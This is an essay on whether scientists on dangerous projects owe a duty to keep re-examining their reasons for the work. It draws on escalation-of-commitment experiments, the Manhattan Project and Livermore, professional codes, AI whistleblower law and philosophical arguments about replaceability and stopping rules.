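It is less clear whether any resignation slowed the research itself. OpenAI started training a model more powerful than Astra on 28 August, and the departures and dismissals that followed do not appear to have stopped its work. Companies have been willing to pay the best researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that these researchers are hard to replace. But Olson describes a television interview in which Coxon said he did strangely little programming himself because AI systems now did so much of it. As companies automate more of this work, one researcher's refusal will probably delay it less, and public testimony may become the main thing a departing researcher can contribute.

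## Why people on a project seldom ask again, and what has been tried to change that

Most of the people in these cases kept working without objection after the reason for the work had weakened, and some, like Feynman, never noticed that it had. Psychologists have studied one possible explanation for fifty years. It is escalation of commitment, the tendency to invest more in a course of action because one has already invested in it, even after bad news. The evidence for other explanations is thinner, and much of it comes from memoirs and an anthropologist's study of the Livermore weapons laboratory.

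### The $20 million decision

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive at a declining company. About half first chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, should get $10 million for research and development. The others were told that another executive had already chosen. All the students then saw five years of results. Some saw that the chosen division had recovered while the other declined further, and the rest saw the opposite. They then divided another $20 million between the divisions.

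Students who had made the first choice themselves gave that division more money if it had done badly than if it had done well. Staw explained this as an attempt to justify their earlier decision. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 American adults recruited online. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants in each study gave the division chosen first.

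| Who made the first choice | Result of that choice | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Bad | 13.0 | 8.4 |
| The participant | Good | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| Someone else | Bad | 9.4 | 7.0 |
| Someone else | Good | 8.4 | 9.0 |

In both studies, people gave more to a division they had picked themselves, by an average of about $1.9 million in 2025. But the effect of bad news reversed in the later study, where participants moved money away from a failing division, including one they had chosen.

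Other attempts to replicate Staw's finding have given it less support. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, ran seven comparisons with 365 business students, changing the decision to one about advertising or product design. All the students had made the first choice themselves, and on average they put 54% of the money back into it after bad results and 55% after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (*Economics and Business Review*, 2021) tested 365 Polish speakers, who favoured the more successful division regardless of who had made the first choice. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result. The related sunk-cost effect, in which money already spent makes people more likely to continue, has better support and appears clearly across 98 pooled results, though its size depends on the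 kind of decision.

Armstrong and colleagues also doubted that Staw had shown anyone making a mistake. His students did not know what return either division would earn on new money, so they could reasonably have backed either one. In a real laboratory, too, a setback may be a good reason to spend more.

These experiments are also hard to apply to dangerous research because they test how people react when a project is failing, and the Manhattan Project was succeeding when the German threat disappeared. The closest match in the table is the participants whose own choice had turned out well, and in 2025 that group committed the most money. This was sensible for investors, whose aim was profit. A physicist whose bomb is nearly finished may feel the same encouragement, even though technical progress is no evidence that anyone still needs the bomb.

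People may also stay committed because others approve of it. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, found that people place more trust in decision makers who escalate their commitment, and that those decision makers are in fact more trustworthy. A laboratory director who stops a programme could therefore lose the confidence of her staff and funders even if she is right. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that past mistakes also affect escalation, and that the effect differs between having persisted with a failing project and having abandoned a promising one.

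### How Livermore's scientists came to see their work as ethical

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, did fieldwork among Livermore's scientists in the late 1980s to learn how they lived with their work. He reported in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) that many had thought about the ethics of the work and found it defensible. They included liberals as well as conservatives, and some had opposed the Vietnam War.

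The Livermore weapons designers who spoke to Gusterson shared the belief that nuclear weapons exist to prevent a war, and that a designer who makes them reliable is therefore saving lives. Some told him they would have more qualms about conventional weapons, because armies actually use those. Most had come to Livermore for interesting physics, excellent equipment and good pay rather than out of devotion to deterrence, and they picked up the ethical argument on the job.

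Gusterson thought the laboratory's routines made this belief feel natural. New scientists waited months for a security clearance while investigators looked into their private lives. Once cleared, they could not discuss their work at home, so the only people who fully understood it were colleagues who had accepted it too. Taking part in a nuclear test worked as an initiation. A successful test showed that the scientists could control the weapon, and Gusterson argued that it also strengthened their faith in deterrence.

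Livermore's scientists had asked whether their work was justified, and their answer rested on a serious argument that many people outside the laboratory accepted. But like Sakharov's argument about the balance of power, it had no obvious point at which it would stop applying. A scientist who had settled the question in her first years at Livermore would rarely meet a fact, or a colleague, that made her reconsider it.

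Gusterson's evidence comes from observation and interviews at one laboratory, Livermore. It cannot show how much the laboratory changed people's minds and how much it attracted people who were already open to the work. An experiment to separate the two would be hard to run.

### Secrecy, divided tasks, fascination and money

Secrecy keeps staff from learning that a reason for their work no longer holds, as Groves apparently intended at Los Alamos. The evidence for this effect is historical, but the mechanism is hardly in doubt, because staff cannot reconsider a project in light of facts they have never heard.

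The experimental evidence on divided tasks is indirect. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies at Yale in the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a man electric shocks, which were fake. Of the 40 participants who pressed the switch themselves, 26 continued to the highest voltage, compared with 37 of 40 who only did a supporting task while someone else pressed it. Most people on a large project have supporting tasks. However, Milgram's sessions lasted about an hour, with an experimenter urging people on, and some participants doubted that the shocks were real, so the figures are a poor guide to how a chemist will behave over five years.

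The evidence that fascination with a technical problem stops people from asking what the work is for comes almost entirely from memoir and testimony, such as Feynman's and Rotblat's. These accounts agree and come from people with little to gain by them, though curiosity may also be a more flattering explanation than ambition. No experiment seems to have tested this.

Psychologists and economists have shown more directly that money biases judgement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a road accident, with real money at stake. When students learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same incentive to win, so the difference came from reading the evidence with a side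 already in mind. A scientist who joins a company and then studies whether its work is justified is in the same position as the students who learned their side first.

An AI researcher may depend on her employer for more than a salary. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the promise. A foreign researcher's visa may also depend on her job. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa who leaves a job normally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Nobody appears to have measured how many people have kept quiet for either reason.

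### Three codes of conduct

Scientists have tried to write the duty to re-examine into professional codes. Four researchers at Uppsala University published the Uppsala Code of Ethics for Scientists in 1984, during the nuclear arms race. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional society for computing, last revised its code in 2018. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, written mainly by Chinese and American specialists with a network of science academies, are a model for institutions writing their own codes.

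| Code | When it calls for a judgement | What should follow | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uppsala, 1984 | At no set time, but it covers research already under way | The scientist stops and publicly explains why | No penalty |
| ACM, 2018 | Repeatedly, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks | Members report the risks, and may need to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing | ACM can discipline or expel a member |
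| Tianjin, 2021 | At all stages of research | Scientists and institutions manage the risk | No penalty, unless an institution adopts its own rules |

The Uppsala Code has the strictest requirement to act. Scientists who judge, after weighing the likelihood and gravity of harm, that their research conflicts with the code "shall discontinue such research". But it sets no time for making that judgement, so a busy scientist could go years without making it and still comply. The code also rules out research aimed at war, so Rotblat would have broken it the day he joined the Manhattan Project, whatever he later learned about Germany. It therefore gives little guidance to someone who began such work for a reason that no longer holds.

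The ACM Code is clearer about repeating risk assessments. Under the code, a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict "requires frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use", or its makers should not deploy it. Frontier AI fits that description well. However, the clause applies to systems in use, and much of the recent alarm concerns unreleased models. Expulsion from ACM is also a mild threat, since programmers can work without belonging to it.

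The Tianjin Guidelines cover a project from the first proposal to publication but, like the American pathogen rules, they are mostly about risk. None of the three codes calls for scientists to check whether the benefit that justified the danger still exists. Someone in Feynman's position in May 1945 could have followed the ACM and Tianjin texts carefully without asking why he was building the bomb.

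The best direct test of whether a code of ethics changes decisions found no effect. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 ethical dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Those told to consider the code answered much as the others did. A single reminder in a survey is a weak treatment, and a code might work better through years of training or by giving an objector something to cite. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility, or measured the effect of the Uppsala or Tianjin texts on anyone's research.

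### Oaths

Scientists can also make a personal promise by taking an oath. The best-known pledge for young scientists came from the American student branch of Pugwash, and Rotblat praised it in his 1995 Nobel lecture. Signers promise to consider the ethical implications of their work "before I take action". The promise lasts for a whole career, but it commits them to consider the ethics before each piece of work begins, when scientists are already most likely to do so.

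Oaths can influence behaviour in the short term. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 British and American participants in a game where they could cheat on taxes for real money. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. But those participants took the oath just before they had the chance to cheat, and they knew exactly what honesty required. A scientist who takes an oath at graduation may face her decision ten years later, and she first has to notice that there is a decision to make. No study appears to have followed scientists who took an oath to see whether they refused or left more projects than others did.

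### The "Right to Warn" letter and whistleblower law

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

The letter's signers wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and to let staff raise concerns openly. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who made confidential information public after other channels had failed. These changes would make it safer to act on a re-examination, but would not oblige anyone to carry one out. The letter's effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI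 had dropped its threat to employees' shares the month before.

Some of these ideas later became law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if no law was broken, which addresses the letter's main complaint. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

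The California law's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside researchers. It would therefore not cover a conversation like the one the dismissed OpenAI researchers had with Greenblatt.

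The European Union's general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, but this helps only if a company has broken the act. In May 2025, US Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers in every state.

These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they make AI workers more willing to speak. Older evidence from corporate fraud suggests that protection may matter less than money. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government often pays whistleblowers a share of what it recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Those rewards come from money recovered after a fraud, so a researcher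 who reports that her company's reason for building a technology no longer holds has nothing comparable to claim.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Setting a stopping condition before bad news arrives has the best experimental support of any remedy. *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), by Itamar Simonson and Staw, compared ways of reducing escalation in a marketing decision. Participants who had set a minimum target in advance, below which they would reconsider, invested less in a losing product. Participants also invested less when they were judged on how they reached their decision rather than on its result. These findings need more testing because Staw's original effect has replicated unevenly.

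Medicine offers stronger evidence from practice. The Women's Health Initiative gave hormone treatment or a placebo to 16,608 American women past menopause and planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. Before the results came in, its statisticians set a limit for excess cases of breast cancer. In 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the cases crossed that limit, an overall index also suggested more harm than benefit, and the board monitoring the data recommended stopping. The trial's sponsor stopped it, so the people who had spent years recruiting patients did not have to decide whether the harm justified stopping.

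Outside review of the evidence matters because people can avoid triggering a rule that depends on their own reports. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied how a bank tried to stop its lenders from supporting failing borrowers. Closer monitoring and handing the loan to a different lender both reduced that support. But some lenders resisted marking a borrower as riskier because that would bring in the bank's managers, and they lent more to those borrowers. A biologist who must halt her experiment if she reports a higher risk has a similar reason to rate the risk low.

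A stopping condition is also weak if the people it binds can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The monitoring board in the hormone trial, by contrast, had no product to sell and no competitor to catch up with.

Some reasons are harder to quantify than breast cancer. The scientists who joined the Manhattan Project because of Germany could still have written down in 1943 what evidence would convince them that the Germans had given up on a bomb, such as the absence of any factory large enough to separate uranium. But they would have needed someone with access to the intelligence to tell them when that evidence arrived, and Groves controlled that access.

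## The arguments for and against the duty

Better codes and stopping rules are worth having only if scientists owe this kind of review in the first place. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Anyone who contributes to a grave, foreseeable danger needs a justification.
2. The justification rests on facts that can change.
3. Once those facts have changed, the old justification no longer supports the work.
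4. The people doing the work can learn of the change at a reasonable cost.

If all four are true, people on a dangerous project must review their reason for it. If that reason has lapsed, they must stop or find a new one that is good enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a government laboratory is building a weapon because a rival state is trying to build one too. The figures here are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. The laboratory's scientists estimate that without their project, there is a 0.3 chance that the rival alone will have the weapon, which would cause 100 units of harm. They also estimate a 0.1 chance that their own project will end in disaster, perhaps through an accident or a theft, causing 50 units of harm. Continuing the project therefore prevents 30 units of expected harm and adds 5. Then the rival's programme collapses, and the chance of a monopoly falls to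 0.01. Continuing now prevents only 1 unit of expected harm but still adds 5.

| Situation | What continuing achieves | Harm that continuing adds | Continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is racing | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Yes |
| The rival's programme has collapsed | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | No |
| It has collapsed, but the project has a new benefit worth 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Yes |
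| It has collapsed, but stopping would remove only a tenth of the project's danger | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 | Yes |

After the rival's collapse, a newly argued benefit must be worth more than 4 units to justify the project. Only the part that no safer project could provide counts. If the new benefit is worth 6 units but a safer method would yield 5 of them, only 1 counts, and the new total of 2 is too small. The last row covers a project where most of the danger would remain even if the work stopped, for instance because a spy has already copied the design.

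With these figures the two sides balance when the rival's chance of a monopoly is one in twenty, so the scientists only have to judge whether the chance is above or below that.

The decision depends heavily on how bad the scientists think a monopoly would be. If they put the harm at 1,000 instead of 100, even a 0.01 chance gives an expected harm of 10, and the project continues. Groves reasoned much like this about a German bomb in 1944. The reasoning is valid, but it can be used to justify continuing any project on a very small chance. Anyone who uses it should also count the small chances that their own project will do enormous harm.

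The example assumes that getting the weapon first would prevent all the harm of a rival monopoly. In the general form of the race argument, it prevents a share *s* of that harm, and racing makes sense only if *s* × *p* × *H* is greater than *q* × *K*. Here *p* is the chance of a rival monopoly, *H* is the harm it would do, *q* is the chance that our own project ends in disaster, and *K* is the harm of that disaster. If *s* is only a tenth, the 30 in the first row becomes 3, and the project was never worth starting.

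The rival's chance also depends on what we do. If the rival is building the weapon because it has seen us building it, our project is causing part of the danger we cite to justify it. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, finds this pattern in smallpox research. After doctors eliminated the disease in nature, the United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen samples of the virus. The Soviet Union apparently made a weapon from it, and American scientists later cited the threat of smallpox weapons as a reason to keep and study their own samples. Koepsell calls this a self-fulfilling justification, because nobody would have needed the research if both countries had destroyed their stocks.

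### Bridgman, Oppenheimer and the freedom of science

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer, did not think scientists should have to answer for the consequences of their discoveries. He wrote in 1947 that understanding nature takes everything the human mind has, so people who attempt it "can dare to accept no handicaps". The following year Time magazine quoted him on the atomic bomb: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

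The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) replies in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* that a job can relieve someone of an ordinary moral duty only if an institution gives that duty to somebody else. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crimes because other people have the job of uncovering them. Nobody has the job of foreseeing what a physicist's experiment might do, so the physicist keeps the duty. The pursuit of knowledge also doesn't justify every method. We forbid testing chemicals on children, for example, even though it might be the best way to learn how the chemicals affect the body.

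She explains what scientists owe using two ordinary kinds of fault. A farmer who burns brush in a dry field without thinking that the fire might spread is negligent. If he knows it might spread and doesn't care, he is reckless. On this account, a physicist who never asked whether the German threat remained was arguably negligent, and one who knew it was gone and carried on without another good reason was reckless.

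Heather Douglas also argues that scientists cannot do all this thinking before they start, because experiments seldom go exactly as planned and researchers have to make unexpected choices along the way. She is writing mainly about the risks of research, but the reasons for doing the research can also change unexpectedly.

Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, reports a weaker version of Bridgman's argument, in which responsibility for consequences would hamper science so much that society would lose more than it gained. This may be true of a duty to trace every consequence of every experiment, but it is much less plausible for a duty that covers only grave dangers and requires an occasional review.

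Jalloh defends Bridgman on narrower grounds. He thinks Bridgman wanted only scientific values, such as intellectual honesty, to count within science, but allowed scientists to use their science for other purposes if they chose. Bridgman did so himself during the war, when his measurements of how uranium and plutonium behave under high pressure helped the designers of the implosion bomb. The Harvard Crimson's *Percy Bridgman Bans Fascists in Fiery Manifesto* reported that he had also refused to help scientists from totalitarian states, so he evidently cared who might use his work. If Jalloh is right, Bridgman objected to other people imposing responsibility on scientists, not to scientists voluntarily reviewing their own reasons.

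Even so, his priorities were unusual. Before the American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, he wrote to Bethe about the remote possibility that a bomb would make the ocean explode. He wanted scientists to do everything they could to rule this out, mainly because the public might suppress science if it later learned that they had been careless. He worried less about the explosion itself, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men".

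Oppenheimer defended the builders of the bomb in a speech to the scientists of Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director. The laboratory republished the speech in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. People had given several reasons for joining the project. One was fear of an enemy bomb, which he said "wore off a little" once it was clear that the Allies would win. Others had joined out of curiosity or a sense of adventure, or because they wanted the world to know what was possible, or because they thought the United States was the safest place to develop such a weapon. Oppenheimer believed all of these reasons, but said that the real one was that the work was "an organic necessity". He said that scientists cannot stop such a thing because they believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power over it.

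Oppenheimer's argument may explain why people stayed, but it does not justify what they did. If scientists could not stop, no change in the facts could matter, yet Rotblat had stopped. Oppenheimer also weakened his case by telling the same audience that atomic weapons involved no revolutionary ideas and that he doubted any of them had learned very much, in a deep sense, from the work. Although the value of knowledge is a good reason to do basic physics, it is a poor reason to build a bomb that teaches physicists little.

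Later in the speech Oppenheimer came closer to Heather Douglas's position. He reminded his colleagues that "we are not only scientists; we are men, too", and that the value of science must lie in the world of men. He also wanted governments to treat any agreement on atomic energy as temporary and reconsider it within a year or two. He was asking for regular review, though as far as anyone knows his own laboratory had met only once to reconsider its work.

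In *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin" but doubted that scientists could do much about how their work was used. He argued that nobody can tell in advance what research will produce, and that a scientist's true responsibility is to the integrity and vigour of science. The unpredictability of research is a fair point about the study of electrons, but everyone who understood the project at Los Alamos knew what a bomb was for and could find out which countries were still at war.

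The philosopher John Forge thinks a reason that is sound at the time is not enough to justify weapons research. In *The Responsible Scientist* (2008), he holds scientists responsible for what they should have foreseen as well as what they intended. In *Designed to Kill* (2012), he argues that weapons research is wrong because it gives people the means to do harm. He thinks that defending one's country now does not justify it, because a design outlasts the war it was meant for and its inventors cannot control who uses it later. In the worked example, he would say that 50 is far too low for the project's harm, because it leaves out the harm done by decades of later users. If he is right, Rotblat was wrong to join, and he left too late. This view is hard to accept if refusing would have left Hitler with the only atomic bomb, but Forge is right that a justification for a weapon should cover the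 years after the emergency.

### Reasons that do not lapse, and rivals who pretend to stop

Some reasons for doing dangerous research do not depend on changing circumstances. A scientist who wants to know whether a virus can spread through the air has the same motive in wartime and peacetime, until she gets the answer. Thomas Douglas, who defined the dual-use problem, points out that scientists could ignore the uses of their work only if the value of knowledge in itself overrode every possible harm. If knowledge mattered that much, governments should pay for hospitals and schools only as far as these help science, which hardly anyone believes. Reasons that do not depend on circumstances are therefore seldom strong enough to justify a grave danger by themselves.

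A scientist may also have promised to finish the work, and her colleagues may have made plans that depend on her. She then owes them notice and a safe handover. But if she and her employer both understood that she joined to counter a threat, the promise does not bind her to keep building the weapon once the threat is gone.

If a rival government knows that scientists abroad will stop their work as soon as its programme appears to end, it can fake the end and carry on in secret. Scientists should include this possibility in their estimate. Suppose that in the worked example they see a one in ten chance that the rival's collapse is a trick, in which case the earlier figure of 0.3 still applies. The overall chance of a monopoly is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039, which is below the balancing point of 0.05, so they should still stop. If they see a one in five chance of a trick, the overall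 chance is 0.068 and they should continue until they have better evidence. The risk of deception is therefore a reason to keep inspecting the rival, and to do so more closely.

### What secrecy and a junior post excuse

Thomas Douglas concedes that if scientists had to assess the likely uses of every experiment and paper, they would have much less time for science. He suggests that a specialist agency could do most of this work for them, or that they could use simple rules, such as expecting research with obvious uses in war to attract military users. Reviewing a project's justification takes even less time if the team wrote down at the start which facts that justification depended on.

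According to Heather Douglas, it is fairly easy to work out what a scientist should have foreseen, because scientists work in close communities and constantly discuss what their results imply. This is much less true of a secret project. A chemist who knows only her own part of the process may have no idea that the enemy has given up, and nobody can fairly blame her for that.

Secrecy does not excuse a scientist from asking whether her work is still justified. If nobody answers, her reason for doing it depends entirely on trust in her superiors. She might be right to trust them for a while. But a report that a rival is six months from success is weak evidence three years later, so her confidence should fall unless somebody gives her newer information. Whoever withholds the facts takes on much of the responsibility. If Groves kept the news about Germany from his scientists to stop them leaving,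 he took over a decision that each of them was entitled to make.

People in junior posts can question a project more easily than they can change it. It would be unreasonable to expect a technician to risk as much as a director who can stop the work, but the technician can at least ask someone she trusts whether the work is still justified. She risks little by doing so unless people on the project are punished for asking, in which case she has learned something important about the project.

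### Leaving the decision to officials

Scientists can appeal to a division of moral labour, which is a more respectable excuse than curiosity or ambition. Unlike scientists, officials answer to the public, see secret intelligence and can weigh a weapon against the country's other needs. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski made a similar argument in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* (1956). He thought such decisions belonged to the nation, and that members of the public who hated scientists for the bomb were trying to shift their own responsibility onto them.

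Thomas Douglas defines scientific isolationism as the view that scientists may decide what to do without judging how others will use the results. He considers four arguments for it and finds the division of moral labour the most promising, because society may be better protected if expert bodies assess the uses of research while scientists concentrate on doing it. But he concludes that even this argument supports only a very weak form of isolationism, with little practical bearing on dual-use research.

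One difficulty with leaving moral questions to others is that somebody has to take them on. Heather Douglas argues that to do all of a scientist's moral thinking, overseers would have to follow every stage of the research and have the power to change it, since important choices arise throughout. This would leave scientists with almost no freedom. She therefore thinks that scientists must either take responsibility or give up control of their work, and that most would take responsibility.

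Officials also need scientists to tell them when a project cannot serve its purpose, as Parnas did with missile defence. Even a scientist who leaves every decision to officials therefore has to review the project's justification.

The remaining objection is that scientists who refuse to help an elected government build a weapon may seem to be putting their own judgement above the voters'. But the government still has to find people willing to do the work, and a scientist who turns down a job does not overrule anybody. The objection has force only if the project cannot go on without her. People often also argue that a scientist who wants to leave is replaceable, but the two objections cannot both be fully true of her.

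A mass refusal is different because it could block a decision that voters made. Scientists who organise one owe the public an explanation and should be willing to listen to the response. They owe less deference when the public made no decision. For example, American voters did not know about the Manhattan Project, and no electorate has chosen how fast AI companies should build more capable systems.

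### The claim that someone else will do it

The replaceability argument is probably the most common reason for staying on a project one no longer believes in. Bernard Williams put it in its most persuasive form in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and has small children, and his wife bears the strain of supporting the family. An older colleague offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with greater zeal.

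If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would develop more slowly. Williams thought this answer overlooked that George's opposition to such weapons is part of who he is, and that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George had to set aside his deepest commitments whenever someone worse would otherwise do the work, he would have no life of his own.

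A critic can reply that George is putting his conscience ahead of other people's safety. Dissent's *Arms and the Man*, a Cold War essay about scientists and weapons research, raises the question of whether refusing is a "purely personal attempt to escape responsibility for the evil of war". This charge would be serious if George could be sure that his refusal would lead to deaths. But Williams stipulated what would happen, whereas a real George would have only the word of his colleague, who wants to fill the post.

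A refusal usually has some effect. Suppose the project in the worked example adds 5 units of expected harm, one scientist's work accounts for a fiftieth of it, and there is a 90% chance that an equally good successor takes over at once. Her departure then prevents 5 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.01 units of expected harm, or ten expected deaths if a unit stands for a thousand deaths. She might still do more good by staying, so she has to compare the two.

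Thomas Douglas adds that timing matters even when the outcome does not change. The flu researchers' pause of 2012 lasted a year because each of them kept to it, and a delay of months or years may be enough to write new rules or prepare a defence. Small delays can also add up, since later discoveries depend on earlier ones. Koepsell objects that saying someone will "eventually" make any given discovery would justify investigating anything, however deadly. Anyone who says this also assumes that our intentions are good and will stay so, and that we can contain what we find.

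Koepsell proposes a rough test in which a scientist adds the likelihood that others will discover and use the dangerous thing to the benefit of studying it now, and goes ahead only if the sum exceeds the risk. For smallpox he suggests 70 for the likelihood, 10 for the benefit and 90 for the risk, so the research fails because the sum is only 80. If a terrorist group turned out to be experimenting with the virus, the likelihood might rise to 85 and the research would pass. The test rightly gives different answers as circumstances change, but adding the first two numbers is a mistake. If others were sure to make a deadly discovery, the test could approve studying it now even if doing so would do no good. It would be better to multiply the two numbers, because the likelihood should increase the value of a useful defence.

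In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither person makes a difference, because the man would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. For Parfit, the people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

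Parfit's definition works well for two gunmen but less well for a laboratory. If 150 physicists are building a bomb and 100 would be enough, any 51 of them could stop it by leaving, so the definition does not single out one group as responsible. A replacement scientist also differs from the second gunman, because the replacement has done nothing yet and would act only if somebody left. Still, most people would not excuse a murderer because another was waiting outside to take over if he changed his mind. Thomas Douglas makes a similar point without Parfit's definition, arguing that a scientist has reason not to join a group that does wrong together even if her own share is insignificant. He compares this with people who cut their carbon emissions although one household hardly affects the climate.

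Another worry is that if the most careful people resign whenever they have doubts, the project will continue with staff who have none. If, in the worked example, a less careful successor would raise the chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.12, leaving would add 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit of harm, far more than the 0.01 units that one ordinary departure prevents.

A conscientious scientist may stay on a dangerous project because she expects that a less careful one would replace her. This is a good reason only if she makes the project safer, and if that benefit outweighs the effect of her skill in speeding up the work or her good name in making it easier to defend. She should be able to point to something that happened because of her, such as a test that her employer would otherwise have skipped. If years go by without an example, the argument has become an excuse for staying.

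### Reviewing is not resigning

None of these arguments shows that a scientist may stop asking whether her research is still justified. If replaceability is a good reason to stay, it depends on who would take over and how they would behave, which can also change. For example, a field that had five qualified people when she joined may have five hundred now.

Most people can meet a duty to review, because it takes only some time and a little courage. Resigning can require a much greater sacrifice, and it does not always reduce the danger. Someone who reviews the work honestly, finds that its justification has lapsed and stays to shut it down safely has met the duty. Resigning in anger without examining the facts does not meet it, even if leaving turns out to be right.

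Scientists can review the justification for their research too often. Heather Douglas quotes the philosopher Hermann Lübbe's description of the traditional view, on which scientists enjoy "freedom from permanent pressure to moral self-reflection". Permanent pressure would harm their work, but reviews at set times do not create it. Scientists could use the worked example to choose the interval. Stopping after the rival's collapse saves 5 − 1 = 4 units. If they think there is a one in ten chance that the rival has collapsed since their last check, a reliable check is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units, and they should make it if the burden of checking is less than that. This might mean checking every few months in a fast-moving war, while once a year may be enough for slow laboratory research. They should also check before any irreversible step, such as a first test or the publication of a method.

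People with a stake in the answer should not be the only ones to check it. In 1999, physicists examined whether a new particle collider in New York State might destroy the Earth. One group calculated a chance of at most about two in a hundred million and called this safe. Another physicist, Adrian Kent, replied that such a risk could mean 120 expected deaths over ten years, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. He wrote that nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to agree on how much risk was acceptable well before anyone proposed to run it.

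Arthur Compton apparently set a limit of this kind during the war. He told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of its destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe, who had done calculations on the problem, later said that such a catastrophe was impossible. Whichever account is right, scientists on the Manhattan Project were able to question their work when the danger was a physics problem, but they were much less thorough in asking whether they still needed the bomb.

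### When acting together is better

Scientists who act together can avoid several of these difficulties. A group is harder to replace or punish than one person, and its members can pool their partial knowledge. C. P. Snow, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, wrote that scientists had little influence over the effects of their work but could have a great deal. Heather Douglas, in *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, argues that even the minimum standards for the scientific community should be more demanding than those for individual scientists. This suits the duty to re-examine because a community, unlike a doctoral student, can pay for independent reviews and negotiate a moratorium.

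Joint action matters most when one person's mistake could harm everybody. Suppose ten scientists each know the details of a dangerous method, and each has an independent one in ten chance of wrongly deciding that the details are safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The curse is a good reason to consult others before revealing secrets, but not before resigning, because one mistaken resignation does limited damage.

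Some astronomers face the same problem over whether to send powerful radio messages to possible civilisations on other planets. According to AI Impacts, critics who feared attracting a hostile civilisation asked for a conference around 2006 and felt that their colleagues ignored them. Twenty-eight scientists and business leaders called in 2015 for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. The astronomers have never agreed on a rule, and a group with a suitable transmitter can send a message even if the others object.

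Scientists who wait for agreement may also end up doing nothing. Rotblat could not have organised a joint departure from Los Alamos, because security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons. A scientist in his position, or one who is the only person to understand a danger, has to decide alone.

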